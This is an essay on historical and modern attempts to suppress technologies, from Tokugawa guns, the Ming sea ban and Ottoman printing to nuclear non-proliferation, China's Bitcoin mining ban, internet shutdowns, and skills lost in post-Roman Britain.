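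On any of these accounts, Japan stopped fighting wars with guns and stopped developing them, but kept the guns it had. It is therefore less an example of disarmament than of a government that halted progress in a technology for two centuries while tolerating its use. The halt lasted because no rival at home or abroad could take advantage of it, which fits Dafoe's account.

Japan did eventually disarm its civilians, after its defeat in 1945, when the Allied occupiers ordered the government to collect all privately held arms. Police inspected households, and officers spread rumours that the occupying troops had special detectors. Enomoto reports that the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and nearly 900,000 Japanese swords by the end of March 1946. She traces Japan's present gun laws to this campaign rather than to the shoguns.

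### Ships in Ming China

The popular story that China abandoned the sea combines two separate decisions. One was the Ming court's decision to end its own voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 it sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He through South-East Asia and into the Indian Ocean, some of them as far as East Africa. The emperors had ordered and paid for these voyages, so ending them was a case of restraint and required no power over anyone outside the government. The expeditions had been expensive, and the court had become more worried about the Mongols on its northern frontier. Merchants had no reason to take over, because the fleets existed to display Chinese power and bring back foreign envoys, which was not profitable.

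The ban on private voyages was a generation older than the court's fleets. Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of the dynasty, declared in 1371 that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea", as translated in *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), a student journal article. He was facing Japanese pirates and rebels at home, and he wanted all foreign trade to go through official tribute missions. Private voyages were therefore illegal throughout the period when the court's own fleets were crossing the Indian Ocean, so the ban did not begin with the decision of 1433.

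His successors repeated the prohibition for two centuries. The Tianshun emperor, who reigned from 1457 to 1464, forbade people in two coastal regions to build ocean-going vessels privately. Offenders faced the most severe punishment, and the state would send their dependants to the frontier for military service. In 1525 the Jiajing emperor closed the entire coast. An emperor could threaten whatever he liked, as Mann observed of imperial China, but he had to carry out his threats in thousands of harbours and creeks through local officials who often profited from the trade or at least tolerated it.

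Smuggling was flourishing by the late 1430s. It became even more profitable a century later, when miners in Japan began producing large amounts of silver. China wanted silver and Japan wanted Chinese silk, but the law forbade merchants to exchange them. Traders met on islands off the coast, where Portuguese ships also called. *The Golden Age of the Wakō* tells the story through one of these traders, Wang Zhi, who came from a family of salt traders. As long as merchants like him cooperated with the coastal patrols, they could generally keep trading.

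Around 1550 the government began to enforce the law. The crackdown destroyed some 1,200 boats, according to the Independent Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade. It ruined Wang Zhi's business, and he became a pirate leader. Many other merchants also turned to piracy, and pirate attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty. In 1567, after the Jiajing emperor's death, the government legalised private foreign trade, and many of the pirates became merchants again.

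A government may crack down because it expects violence, so a rise in attacks after a crackdown does not prove that the crackdown caused it. To test whether the ban turned merchants into pirates, Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, compared coastal prefectures by how suitable they were for making silk, the most valuable export. If the ban was the cause, attacks should have risen most where merchants had most to lose. After enforcement began, the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures better suited to silk.

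Japanese silver had also made the silk districts richer and more tempting to rob, which weakens the economists' comparison. But the silver boom began in the 1530s, well before the jump in attacks, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fall in piracy is harder to interpret, because Ming commanders won several campaigns against the pirates in the years before 1567 and probably deserve some of the credit that the economists give to free trade.

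Historians have also argued about who the pirates were. Chinese scholars of the 1930s to 1960s tended to describe them as Japanese invaders, and the Chinese word for them, *wokou*, means Japanese bandits. Japanese scholars paid more attention to the failure of the official tribute trade, which left smuggling as the alternative. Most of the pirates of the 1550s were Chinese. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* gives two main causes for the great growth in piracy, the maritime ban and a shortage of money in China at a time when Japan had plenty of silver.

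The ban was formally in force for 196 years, but the government enforced it strictly for only about 17 of them, and coastal security was at its worst in those years. The state never stopped private shipping. The giant state fleet did disappear from Chinese waters, because the state was its only customer and stopped ordering ships.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

European printers produced millions of books in the sixteenth century. In the Ottoman Empire, which then ruled much of the Middle East and south-eastern Europe, Muslims kept copying books by hand for another two hundred years or more. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

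Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing to a rumour among early modern European scholars. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians presented it as established fact. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes, she concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban. In her view, Europeans believed that printing had made them superior and wanted to explain why the Ottomans did without it.

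Her argument does not rule out that a sultan issued such an order, since documents of that age are easily lost. But any order must have been narrower than the legendary ban on all printing, because Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early report of a ban really concerned non-Muslims who wanted to print in the language of the Muslim rulers, but he is not sure that Ghobrial is right.

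There is better evidence that the Ottomans were reluctant to print than that printing was prohibited. Pearse quotes a sixteenth-century European who wrote that the Turks could not yet be persuaded to print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. The same writer says they refused public clocks for fear of weakening the authority of the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. He was an outsider and may have repeated what other foreigners told him, but he describes an attitude among the people and does not mention a sultan's decree.

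In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree authorising a press in Istanbul, at the request of İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, and his partners. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the decree listed ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. But they remained few. Müteferrika printed only seventeen titles between 1729 and 1742, mostly histories, dictionaries and works of geography, in editions of roughly 500 to 1,000 copies. After his death the press was idle for most of the next forty years.

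Ottoman printing began to spread widely only in the nineteenth century. Schwartz identifies Cairo as the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture in *Meaningful Mediums*. The government there began printing in the 1820s, and commercial printing firms followed in the 1850s. Those firms appeared more than a century after a sultan had publicly endorsed printing, so a ban cannot explain the later part of the delay and may not explain any of it.

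A rival explanation is that the sultan restricted printing to protect his own legitimacy. On this account, he relied on religious scholars to tell his subjects to obey him, and cheap books would have weakened the scholars' authority by loosening their control over learning. This resembles the political replacement effect, except that the ruler fears losing his supporters rather than being displaced by a new class. The terms of 1727 fit this explanation quite well, because they did not allow the press to print the Quran or other religious works. However, the leading religious official approved the press, which he is unlikely to have done if he had thought printing itself was a threat.

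Another explanation is that few people wanted printed books. The empire had a large and long-established trade in manuscripts. Arabic script, in which Ottoman Turkish was written, is also harder to print than the Latin alphabet because most letters join and change shape with their position, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. Müteferrika's modest output suggests weak demand, but he was not allowed to print religious books, which were probably the largest part of the market, so his experience does not show which explanation is right.

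In *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, Schwartz distrusts the question of why the Ottomans did not print. She argues that historians who keep asking it after they stop blaming a ban still assume that printing would have revolutionised Ottoman society. She attributes this habit to the field's origins in the study of European printing. Her point is useful for compiling lists of suppressed technologies, because slow adoption is not evidence that anyone is holding a technology back if people have a cheap alternative that suits them.

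### British artisans and machines

Britain imposed an embargo on foreign rivals but let its own manufacturers use the new machines freely. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to leave for rival countries and set penalties for anyone who enticed them abroad. At the time, it worried mainly about losing iron founders and watchmakers. Its attention shifted to textile machinery in the second half of the century, as inventors mechanised cotton spinning.

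France made the most determined effort to acquire British technology. For several decades its government employed John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart dynasty. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a page by ERIH, a European network of industrial museums and monuments, Holker reported on English methods, obtained samples of tools and products, and persuaded experienced workmen to bring their skills to France. Parliament responded with a series of Acts that banned the export of essential tools and machines and restricted the travel of skilled workers.

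Foreigners wanted the workmen because the machines were of limited use without them. There were hardly any reliable textbooks or trade journals, and much of the craft was tacit. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, countries that bought British machinery or obtained the designs often made little progress until British engineers came to help. Customs officers could find a spinning frame by opening a crate, but they could not tell by looking at a passenger whether he knew how to build one.

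Samuel Slater was the most famous such passenger. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had created the modern cotton mill. In 1789 Slater sailed for New York after hearing that Americans would pay well for people with his experience. He took no drawings or models. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, he met the merchant Moses Brown, who owned spinning machines of Arkwright's type that nobody could get to work properly. Slater rebuilt them largely from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton yarn by water power.

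Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about twenty years behind. The law explains only part of that delay. The American colonies were at war or recovering from it for many of those years, and they were short of capital and skilled labour. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* studies how the machines reached the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820, and finds that the timing depended on the market, technical difficulties, and efforts on both sides to speed up the transfer or prevent it. Philadelphia's entrepreneurs also took only the parts of the technology that suited them, so a machine's absence there does not always mean that the embargo kept it out.

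The British state had far more infrastructural power than Ming China. It had a professional customs service, and the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, helped coordinate the controls. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) examines the Board's records from 1780 to 1843. He credits the officials with great ingenuity but finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

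The embargo also lost support among the people it was supposed to protect. Grace's Guide notes that many British industrialists opposed it. Machine-makers lost foreign customers, and critics pointed out that foreigners who could not buy British machines would try harder to develop their own. Textile manufacturers had more to gain from keeping the machines in Britain, so as machine-building became a large industry, the embargo increasingly protected them at the expense of the machine-makers.

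In 1824 Parliament repealed the laws that banned artisans from emigrating, but it kept the ban on exporting many kinds of machinery until 1843. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exceptions. For nineteen years, a British mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his former employer could not legally export there without a licence.

Every country that seriously wanted the machines eventually got them, so this embargo failed in the long run. It is much harder to tell whether it prolonged Britain's lead by some years. Britain remained the leading industrial country throughout, but it might have done so without any restrictions. Economists who later attacked the laws were arguing for free trade, so their accounts may be biased, and historians cannot compare Britain with a similar country that let its artisans leave.

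### How the attempts compare

Because the two Chinese policies worked so differently, the table lists them separately.

| Case | Kind of power | Kind of stop | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese guns | Despotic power over the lords; daily control through domains and villages | Partial suppression: licensed making and ownership, little development | About 250 years, from 1607 to the 1850s | Foreign military pressure |
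| Chinese state voyages | Control of the court's own spending | Restraint | From 1433; the Ming never resumed them | Nothing under the Ming |
| Chinese private sea trade | Despotic power, with weak infrastructural power on the coast | Suppression | 1371–1567, strictly enforced from about 1550 | Smuggling and piracy, then legalisation |
| Ottoman printing | Despotic power, perhaps never used | Alleged suppression | Unproven; official permission came in 1727 | Wide adoption came only in the nineteenth century |
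| British artisans and machines | Strong infrastructural power, limited by divided business interests | Embargo | Artisans 1719–1824; machines until 1843 | Leaks through emigrants, and pressure from exporters |

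## Modern bans whose results can be counted: nuclear weapons, Bitcoin mining and internet access

Historians of Tokugawa guns and Ming smuggling rely on scattered village registers and officials' complaints. Much better figures exist for three more recent attempts to stop a technology: governments' efforts since 1945 to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, and several governments' internet shutdowns, which lasted days or weeks. These figures still need careful reading. For example, China's ban appeared to have ended Bitcoin mining there in August 2021, but a month later it appeared to have only halved the country's share.

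### Nuclear weapons: the forecasts and the count

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that between 15 and 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. The most recent to join was North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, contrasts the bomb with jet engines, radar and electronic computers, which date from the same decade and have spread throughout the world.

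Kennedy based his warning on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel did so by then. India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any, so the list was half right in the end. McNamara was much less accurate in expecting many more countries to follow as the cost of a weapon fell to between a half and a fifth of its previous level.

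A failed forecast is poor evidence that policy succeeded, because the forecast may have been bad. Robichaud cites a survey of predictions from 1949 to 1964, most of which were that the bomb would inevitably spread to new countries, partly because forecasters thought the barriers were technical rather than political. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to, but he was generalising from a handful of cases. Kennedy also had a reason to sound alarming, since he wanted support for a nuclear test ban treaty.

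Counting the governments that took an interest is more informative. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) finds that 31 states at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of the paper gives sixteen launches, and scholars still disagree about how to classify some cases.) Of the ten, only South Africa has given up its weapons, which leaves today's nine nuclear-armed states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but these were Soviet weapons left on their soil, which they exchanged for economic and security assistance.

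Of the 31 governments that explored nuclear weapons, 21 stopped before acquiring one, and about two-thirds of those 21 stopped before launching a programme. The true proportion that stopped may be higher, because a government that briefly considered the bomb and dropped the idea may have left no record. But exploring can mean little more than commissioning a study, so not all 21 turned down a weapon they could have had.

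### Why so few states built the bomb

A nuclear bomb is hard to make mainly because it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from specialised plants that are expensive to build. During the Second World War, American bomb project officials tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore. This did not delay the Soviet Union for long. In a 1949 report, US intelligence estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test came within months of the report.

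Scarce material made the bomb expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea both built it despite being poor. About two dozen countries now have some of the capability needed to make one but don't use it, and scarcity cannot explain why they have no bomb.

However, capability does seem to affect what governments want. *Spreading Temptation* examines more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received such help became more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was only a research reactor or training for scientists. A government that already wants a bomb may also be keener to sign such agreements, so cause and effect are hard to separate. If the help was a cause, the United States encouraged the spread that Kennedy feared, because its Atoms for Peace programme shared civil nuclear facilities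 with other countries from the 1950s.

The second explanation is inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty was weak at first. China and France stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had weapons programmes. Members also chose which sites to declare. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It then drew up stricter rules, but these apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them.

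Meanwhile, India's nuclear test in 1974 had alarmed exporters. They agreed on a list of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed the club that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries on both sides of the Cold War ran this embargo jointly, so buyers could no longer play one seller off against another. Smugglers still got around it, most famously the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Sweden, Canada and Australia, which were among the first countries to consider a bomb, had all decided against one before the exporters tightened their rules, so the embargo cannot explain their decisions.

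Alliances explain some of these decisions better. The United States promised to protect allies that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Of the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb, West Germany, Japan and Australia were American allies. Sweden, the fourth, was neutral but also gave up the idea. Britain and France built bombs even though they were American allies.

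Governments have also used force and sanctions against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud thinks sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but deter others from starting programmes.

He gives the most weight to two simpler explanations: most leaders weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided that they did not want the bomb, and a norm against acquiring it developed over time. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a regional treaty renouncing nuclear weapons, which assured each of them that its neighbours were not building any. The norm is the hardest of these explanations to test. A leader who drops a weapons programme to keep an ally's protection will probably say that he did it for peace, and historians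 may later find only that public explanation. Still, two dozen capable countries without a bomb are strong evidence that restraint contributed more than the embargo did, though the embargo helped by making restraint more attractive.

The countries that already had the bomb did not show the same restraint. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

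Nearly every country now belongs to the treaty, which has 191 signatories. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran, a member, has the most disputed programme. Its government once pursued a weapon in secret and was caught. Robichaud believes it might already have succeeded with more patience, because the treaty lets members enrich uranium for civil use, which can bring them very close to a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. The attacks may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but they may also have convinced Iran's leaders that they need one.

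### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Specialised computers maintain its records by competing to guess the solution to a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the winning machine receives new coins. This is called *mining*. The *hashrate* is the number of guesses all the machines together make per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. China had more mining than any other country when its government banned it in June 2021. A state with a great deal of both of Mann's kinds of power was therefore trying to stop a large computing industry.

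Nobody can directly observe where all the machines are. Most miners join *pools*, which share the winnings, and connect to their servers over the internet. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, several pools use internet addresses to locate their miners and provide totals for each country, which the Centre scales up to the whole network. The sample covers only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate, and pools once headquartered in China dominate it, which may exaggerate China's share. Miners can also make their connection appear to come from another country. They normally have little reason to do this because a slower connection costs them money, but a ban gives them a reason to hide their location.

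*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the Cambridge figures for the period before the ban, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) extends them to January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the service combines data from mining pools with information on machine sales and the software that runs the machines. The table draws on Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and two later updates of the same title by Philpot (2026).

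| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021, after the ban | 0% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
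| Early 2026 | 11.7% | Philpot |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

China's reported share of zero was almost certainly false. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported in October 2021 that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China, as the data then showed. The next set of figures put the country back in second place. Miners could hardly have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many never stopped, but hid behind foreign internet addresses during the summer and then became less cautious. The data had put Germany's share at about 3 per cent and Ireland's at about 2 per cent, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

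Even so, the ban shut down many machines for a time. Analysts can estimate the total hashrate from how fast the network solves its puzzles, without knowing where any machine is. It fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. The Ghanaian news site Citi Newsroom reported Cambridge's estimate that the crackdown initially cut worldwide mining by 38 per cent. China had 46 per cent of the world's mining in April, so if miners elsewhere kept running as before, most of China's capacity must have gone offline.

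The ban's longer-run effect on China's share is harder to measure, because the share was already falling. Between September 2019 and April 2021 it fell by about 1.6 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 32 per cent by January 2022 without any ban. The measured share was 21 per cent, so on this rough estimate the ban accounts for 11 of the 25 points that China lost after April. Part of the earlier fall may only reflect a change in the sample, which gained an American pool, Foundry, in February 2021.

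The later estimates are lower, but the two series use different methods, so the drop from 21 to 14 per cent between them may not be real. Changes within the Hashrate Index series are clearer evidence of enforcement. About 400,000 machines went offline in the Xinjiang region in December 2025, and the estimate for China fell from 145 to 125 EH/s. Officials were able to shut down so many machines in one region, which suggests that miners had survived there for four years mainly because nobody was looking hard for them. By mid-2026 the estimate had fallen to 115 EH/s. China's share nevertheless rose slightly in the first half of the year, because a fall in the price of Bitcoin was driving miners out of business elsewhere too.

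The 115 EH/s is probably more than China had before the ban. Cambridge described the world total of 194 EH/s in December 2021 as an almost complete recovery from the ban. If the earlier total was about 200 EH/s, China's 46 per cent share would have been 92 EH/s. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the industry may still use fewer machines and less power than it did before the ban. But if the ban's purpose was to end mining, it has failed. It did drive out large, openly run mining farms, and China has not regained the dominant position it held in 2019.

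### Where the mining went

Much of the mining that left China continued elsewhere. World hashrate recovered nearly all of its losses within six months and set a new record in February 2022. Cambridge researchers quoted by Citi Newsroom said a partial recovery in July and August showed that some Chinese machines were running again overseas. They inferred this from the totals because they could not track individual machines.

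The United States gained the most. Its hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, when it had 38 per cent of the world total. Not all of this growth came from China's losses, because American capacity had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021. Kazakhstan, which borders China and has plentiful energy, went from 8 per cent of world hashrate in April to 18 per cent in August. It then had power cuts, and its government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites. Russia's share rose to 11 per cent in August but fell below 5 per cent by January. Miners may have thought Russia was politically risky, because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

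Research cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's ban also increased Bitcoin's environmental damage. Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved with the seasons. In the rainy months of 2020, up to 61 per cent of the country's mining took place in Sichuan, which had cheap hydroelectric power. In the dry season, much of it returned to Xinjiang, where most of the electricity came from coal. Miners who left the country lost access to Sichuan's hydroelectric power.

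The Chinese government largely left the manufacture of mining machines alone. The Chinese firms Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan are still the main manufacturers, according to *China's Bitcoin Mining Isn't Dead*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist. China therefore suppressed the use of these machines at home while its companies kept supplying them to the rest of the world.

Some bans on mining are narrower than they sound. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot quotes an analyst who says that the state runs most of the country's mining, using electricity that the national grid cannot absorb, and that the ban is aimed at private miners who draw on the strained residential supply. If so, the rise in hashrate need not mean that enforcement failed.

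Damage to Iran's power supply reduced Bitcoin mining more than any of the bans shown on Philpot's map. The country's hashrate fell from about 9 to about 2 EH/s after the American and Israeli attacks of February 2026, which hit energy infrastructure and forced emergency power cuts.

### Switching off the internet

Bitcoin miners also need an internet connection. In January 2022, during violent protests, Kazakhstan shut down its internet for a week, and miners there had to stop work. The shutdown shows how quickly a government can stop an activity that depends on a network it controls, even when that activity is not the target. Nearly all of a country's internet traffic passes through a few cables and licensed companies, so an order to those companies can cut off millions of people within minutes.

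Even a poor state with little infrastructural power can give such an order. In September 2025 the Taliban government of Afghanistan cut fibre-optic connections in several provinces, saying it wanted to prevent immorality. On 29 September the internet went down across the country. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded connectivity at around 1 per cent of normal, and mobile phone service largely failed. Banks could not operate normally, and airlines cancelled flights at Kabul airport. The connection returned on 1 October, after about two days.

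Iran's shutdown of January 2026, which the government imposed during mass protests, was about as severe and lasted for weeks. Iran was better prepared for a long shutdown because it had spent years building a domestic network on which banks and official services can run without the global internet. The government could therefore keep the outside connection closed with less harm to itself. The harm to everyone else was still heavy, since businesses that sold online lost their customers.

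Satellite internet is harder for a government to switch off because the signal does not pass through the country's cables. In 2025, Iran's parliament made it a crime to use Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, without a license. Outside estimates put the number of terminals in the country between tens of thousands and about 100,000, so the ban has failed to eliminate them. But Iran has about 90 million people, so even the highest estimate means one terminal for every 900 people. The shutdown cut off almost everyone else, which was probably what the government cared about most during the protests.

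### Visibility, suppliers and cooperation

The table compares the cases by how easily a government can find the equipment, who supplies it, and whether other states help. It lists ordinary internet lines and satellite terminals separately because their results were so different.

| Target | Visibility | Suppliers | Help from other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fuel plants are large, though some states hid them | Few, and coordinated since 1974 | Extensive, even between Cold War rivals | Nine nuclear states out of 31 that explored the idea |
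| Bitcoin mining in China | Large farms are easy to find, small scattered ones are not | Mainly three Chinese firms, which stayed in business | None; other countries took in the miners | A large cut at first, then about an eighth of the world total in 2026 |
| Internet lines in Afghanistan and Iran | Cables and operators are easy to find | A few licensed companies | None needed | Nearly everyone offline, for days or weeks |
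| Satellite terminals in Iran | Small and portable | Mainly one American company | Little | Tens of thousands in use despite the ban |

Visibility is the explanation that best fits the results. Governments controlled large plants and cables well but struggled with equipment that fits in a shed or on a roof, which agrees with Sandberg's survey of bans. Visibility also depends on how hard a government looks. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who visited only the sites it had declared, whereas Chinese officials found hundreds of thousands of small machines in Xinjiang once they made the effort.

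A ban depends less on how many suppliers there are than on whether they cooperate. Starlink is close to being the only supplier of satellite internet, but it belongs to an American company over which Iran has little hold. The main makers of Bitcoin mining machines were in China, which could have put far more pressure on them than it did. The few nuclear exporters agreed among themselves what not to sell, as the United States and its allies have tried to do with AI chips.

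Cooperation between states matters most when an activity can move. Other countries welcomed the miners who left China, so the ban changed the location of mining much more than the amount. A scientist whose government gave up the bomb could not simply take the programme to a neighbouring country, partly because the neighbour had usually signed the same treaty. An internet shutdown needs no foreign help because it targets people inside the country.

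Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and demand may explain the results just as well. A bomb is of little use to a country with a reliable ally and no dangerous enemy, and most governments concluded that they did not need one. Mining is profitable for anyone with cheap electricity. People want the internet all the time, which helps to explain why the Afghan shutdown ended after two days. The number of people who must obey also varies widely. The campaign against nuclear weapons had to influence about thirty governments, and diplomats could meet their leaders in person. China had to find and deter an unknown number of miners who had good reason to hide.

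## Archaeological and written evidence of skills lost after states collapsed

Governments often fail to stop people from making things they want, yet some technologies have disappeared without anyone forbidding them. Several of the best-known cases followed the collapse of a state. Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel around the end of Roman rule. Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries after their palaces burned. Western Europeans stopped building large concrete vaults after the western Roman Empire fell. Some of these societies did forget how to do these things, as people commonly say, but in other cases the makers had only lost their customers.

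### What excavation can show

Archaeologists can see that people stopped making something, but they have to infer that people no longer knew how. If wheel-made pots disappear from the layers after a certain date, the last potters may have died without training anyone, or they may have lost their buyers and taken up farming while still knowing how to throw a pot. The broken pottery in the ground would look the same in either case. The difference lasts only about a lifetime, because when people stop practising a craft, those who know it eventually die without having taught it.

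A collapse also makes the evidence worse. Archaeologists date Roman sites largely by the pots and coins in them. When people stop making those pots and receiving new coins, their houses become hard to date, and a century can seem to have had fewer people than it did. Timber buildings leave much fainter traces than stone ones, so a society that has become poorer and builds in timber instead of stone may seem almost to have vanished.

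Better evidence of lost knowledge comes from cases where a later customer wanted something, could pay for it, and found nobody nearby who could make it. In the 670s Benedict Biscop, a Northumbrian nobleman who had become a monk, wanted a stone church for his new monastery at Wearmouth, in northern England. According to Bede, a historian who grew up in the community, Biscop went to Gaul for masons who could build in the Roman manner. He later sent there for glassmakers, because nobody in Britain knew the craft, and they taught it to the local people. Bede was honouring his founder and may have exaggerated how little the English could do, but Biscop's need to hire masons from abroad is still stronger evidence of a lost skill than timber halls are.

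### Britain after the Roman army left

Rome ruled most of Britain for more than three and a half centuries, until about AD 410. *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021), by the historian Robin Fleming, describes the aftermath. *School Notes* (2021), a notice from her university, Boston College, reports that towns, the money economy and the functioning state collapsed in the lowlands in the generations on either side of 400. Skills in smelting iron and copper, making planks, quarrying, tanning and gardening largely disappeared, as did the knowledge needed to build in stone and to make wheel-thrown, kiln-fired pots.

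Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian and archaeologist at Oxford, argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that Britain's economy sank below its Iron Age level. People in the south-east had used coins and wheel-made pots before the Roman conquest, but their descendants in the later fifth century had neither.

The army's role in the economy connects the end of Roman government in Britain with the end of Roman pottery there. In the second century, the army had about 40,000 men in Britain, an eighth of the empire's forces, according to *Britain after Rome*, a London Review of Books review of an earlier book by Fleming. The government raised taxes to feed and pay these men, who spent their pay in towns and the settlements outside their forts. Army transport also carried goods for private merchants, allowing them to sell over longer distances than they could have afforded on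 their own. In his review of *The Material Fall*, Simon Esmonde Cleary notes that Fleming begins with how the late Roman state's need for resources shaped the whole British economy.

Specialist craftsmen depended on the resulting markets. The Nene Valley, around the Roman town of Durobrivae, was a leading centre of pottery production, according to Peterborough Archaeology. A full-time potter with a large kiln makes far more pots than his neighbours can use, so he needs customers over a wide area and a form of payment they all accept. New bronze coins stopped reaching Britain in quantity soon after 400, and a usurper took much of the remaining army to Gaul in 407. Towns including Durobrivae emptied, and the potters lost their markets. A potter who was 30 in 410 would have been 60 in 440, and if he had spent those years farming and had taken no apprentice, the tacit part of his craft would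 have been lost when he died.

People in Britain went on building pots by hand and firing them in bonfires, which a household can do. Potters in England did not begin to use the wheel again for about three centuries.

Shrinking trade does not always destroy skills. According to the *London Review of Books* article, as less imperial cash and fewer supplies reached Britain, imports fell and local industries such as the Oxfordshire potteries grew up to replace them. The potteries failed only when their customers within Britain disappeared too.

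The other losses had somewhat different causes. Coins stopped circulating because the imperial government stopped sending them. Most had come from mints on the Continent, so the British had little minting skill to forget. Stone building had relied on towns, officials and the owners of large villas, and few of these were still commissioning anything by 450. Anyone who did want cut stone could take it from the ruins, so there was much less reason to quarry. Settlers from across the North Sea also brought their own traditions of handmade pottery and timber halls, so some of the change may reflect their habits rather than a loss of skill.

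### Metal pollution at Aldborough

Iron is the most surprising item on Fleming's list, because farmers and warriors need it whatever happens to the government. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* that people in at least one part of Yorkshire never stopped making iron.

Aldborough was the administrative centre of a Roman district on the edge of the Yorkshire Dales, which are rich in lead. The researchers drilled a core nearly six metres long from an old channel of the River Ure, 500 metres from the town. After the main river moved away, seasonal floods added thin layers of mud to the channel, and smoke from furnaces and forges deposited metal on each new surface. The team sampled the upper part of the core in two-centimetre units and measured 56 elements. Soil contains metals naturally, so they compared lead,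 silver and iron with titanium, which comes almost entirely from natural dust. A rise in iron relative to titanium points to human activity.

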